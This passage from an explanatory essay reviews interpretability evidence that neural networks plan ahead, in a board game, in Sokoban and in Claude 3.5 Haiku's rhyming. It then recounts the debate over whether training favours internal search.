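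This was good evidence that the network represented future moves and used them, but the puzzles had been chosen because looking ahead was likely to matter in them. The network had also learned partly by imitating the results of the program's search, so planning played some part in its training. In 2025, Diogo Cruz extended the work and found signs that the network looked up to seven moves ahead and considered alternative lines. How much it looked ahead varied greatly between positions.

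Sokoban provides a case in which training involved no search. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and can't pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game by trial and reward. They could read from its activity which way it would push a box from each square, well before it did so. These plans improved when the network had extra time to compute. When they altered the activity to represent a different plan, the network tended to follow that plan, so the activity influenced its moves.

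Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of how a similar network does this. It extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, the network erases its last few steps, and another path can replace it. The connections that extend the paths encode how each move changes a box's position, which is part of a forward model, and nobody programmed this in. However, both groups studied networks of the same general design, with an internal layout that matches the game's grid, which may make such plans unusually easy to learn.

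Language models write text one piece at a time, but at least one has shown signs of planning ahead. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found signs of planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method captures only part of what the model computes.

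Two later studies differ on how common this is. Jatin Nainani and colleagues (2025) set strict criteria for planning and found that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, completed the same kind of poem by improvising. It planned in some programming tasks and improvised in other, very similar ones. In 2026, Jim Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on many models. By changing a model's activity at the end of the first line, they could change both the eventual rhyme and the words leading up to it, even in models with about a billion adjustable numbers, fewer than Gemma-2-2B has. They concluded that this kind of planning is widespread. But steering a model towards a rhyme doesn't show that it picks one in advance without such intervention, which may partly explain the different findings.

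The couplet is better evidence of a goal than of simulation. The model chooses a word several words before writing it, and that choice affects the words in between. The experiment doesn't show that the model first drafted a whole line ending in "rabbit" and another ending in "habit" and compared them.

### Does training favour search?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training tends to favour compact solutions, and that a search procedure is often more compact than a long list of correct responses. A network that can search for a good move doesn't have to store the right move for every position.

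*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that a method can be short to describe but extremely slow to run. For example, one sentence is enough to tell someone to sort a pack of cards by shuffling it until the cards happen to be in order, but even ten cards would take about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Ordinary training fixes the network's size in advance, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do in a row, for instance to 50. Any calculation the network uses to compare options can't be used to pick a good option directly. The essay therefore argues that training is more likely to produce large collections of rules of thumb than searches.

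It makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving randomly generated mazes. Sokoban levels are similar, since a small change in the walls can change the whole solution. The network that plans its pushes is therefore a weaker counterexample than it seems.

The essay also limits its argument to search, which it defines as evaluating several candidates and returning the best. A network without search could still represent an outcome and steer towards it. One commenter expected networks to learn many rules of thumb and use them to search more efficiently. The essay's author agreed that search is a matter of degree.

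Wentworth rejected the definition. He thinks of search as a general ability to take in a problem and return a plan that solves it. People are good at this, but they may consider only a few dozen possible solutions to a hard problem and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Other readers objected that this makes search mean little more than problem-solving. Some methods also solve equations directly, without trying any candidates, and it would be strange to call them searches. Wentworth answered that his definition excludes methods that work on only a few kinds of problem.

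The Sokoban network doesn't fit either definition well. It extends a few partial paths and drops the blocked ones rather than evaluating many complete plans, and it can solve only Sokoban. Still, it represents where a box will go, uses part of a forward model to work this out, and chooses its next push based on the result. A system can therefore use predicted outcomes to choose what to do without listing and ranking its options.
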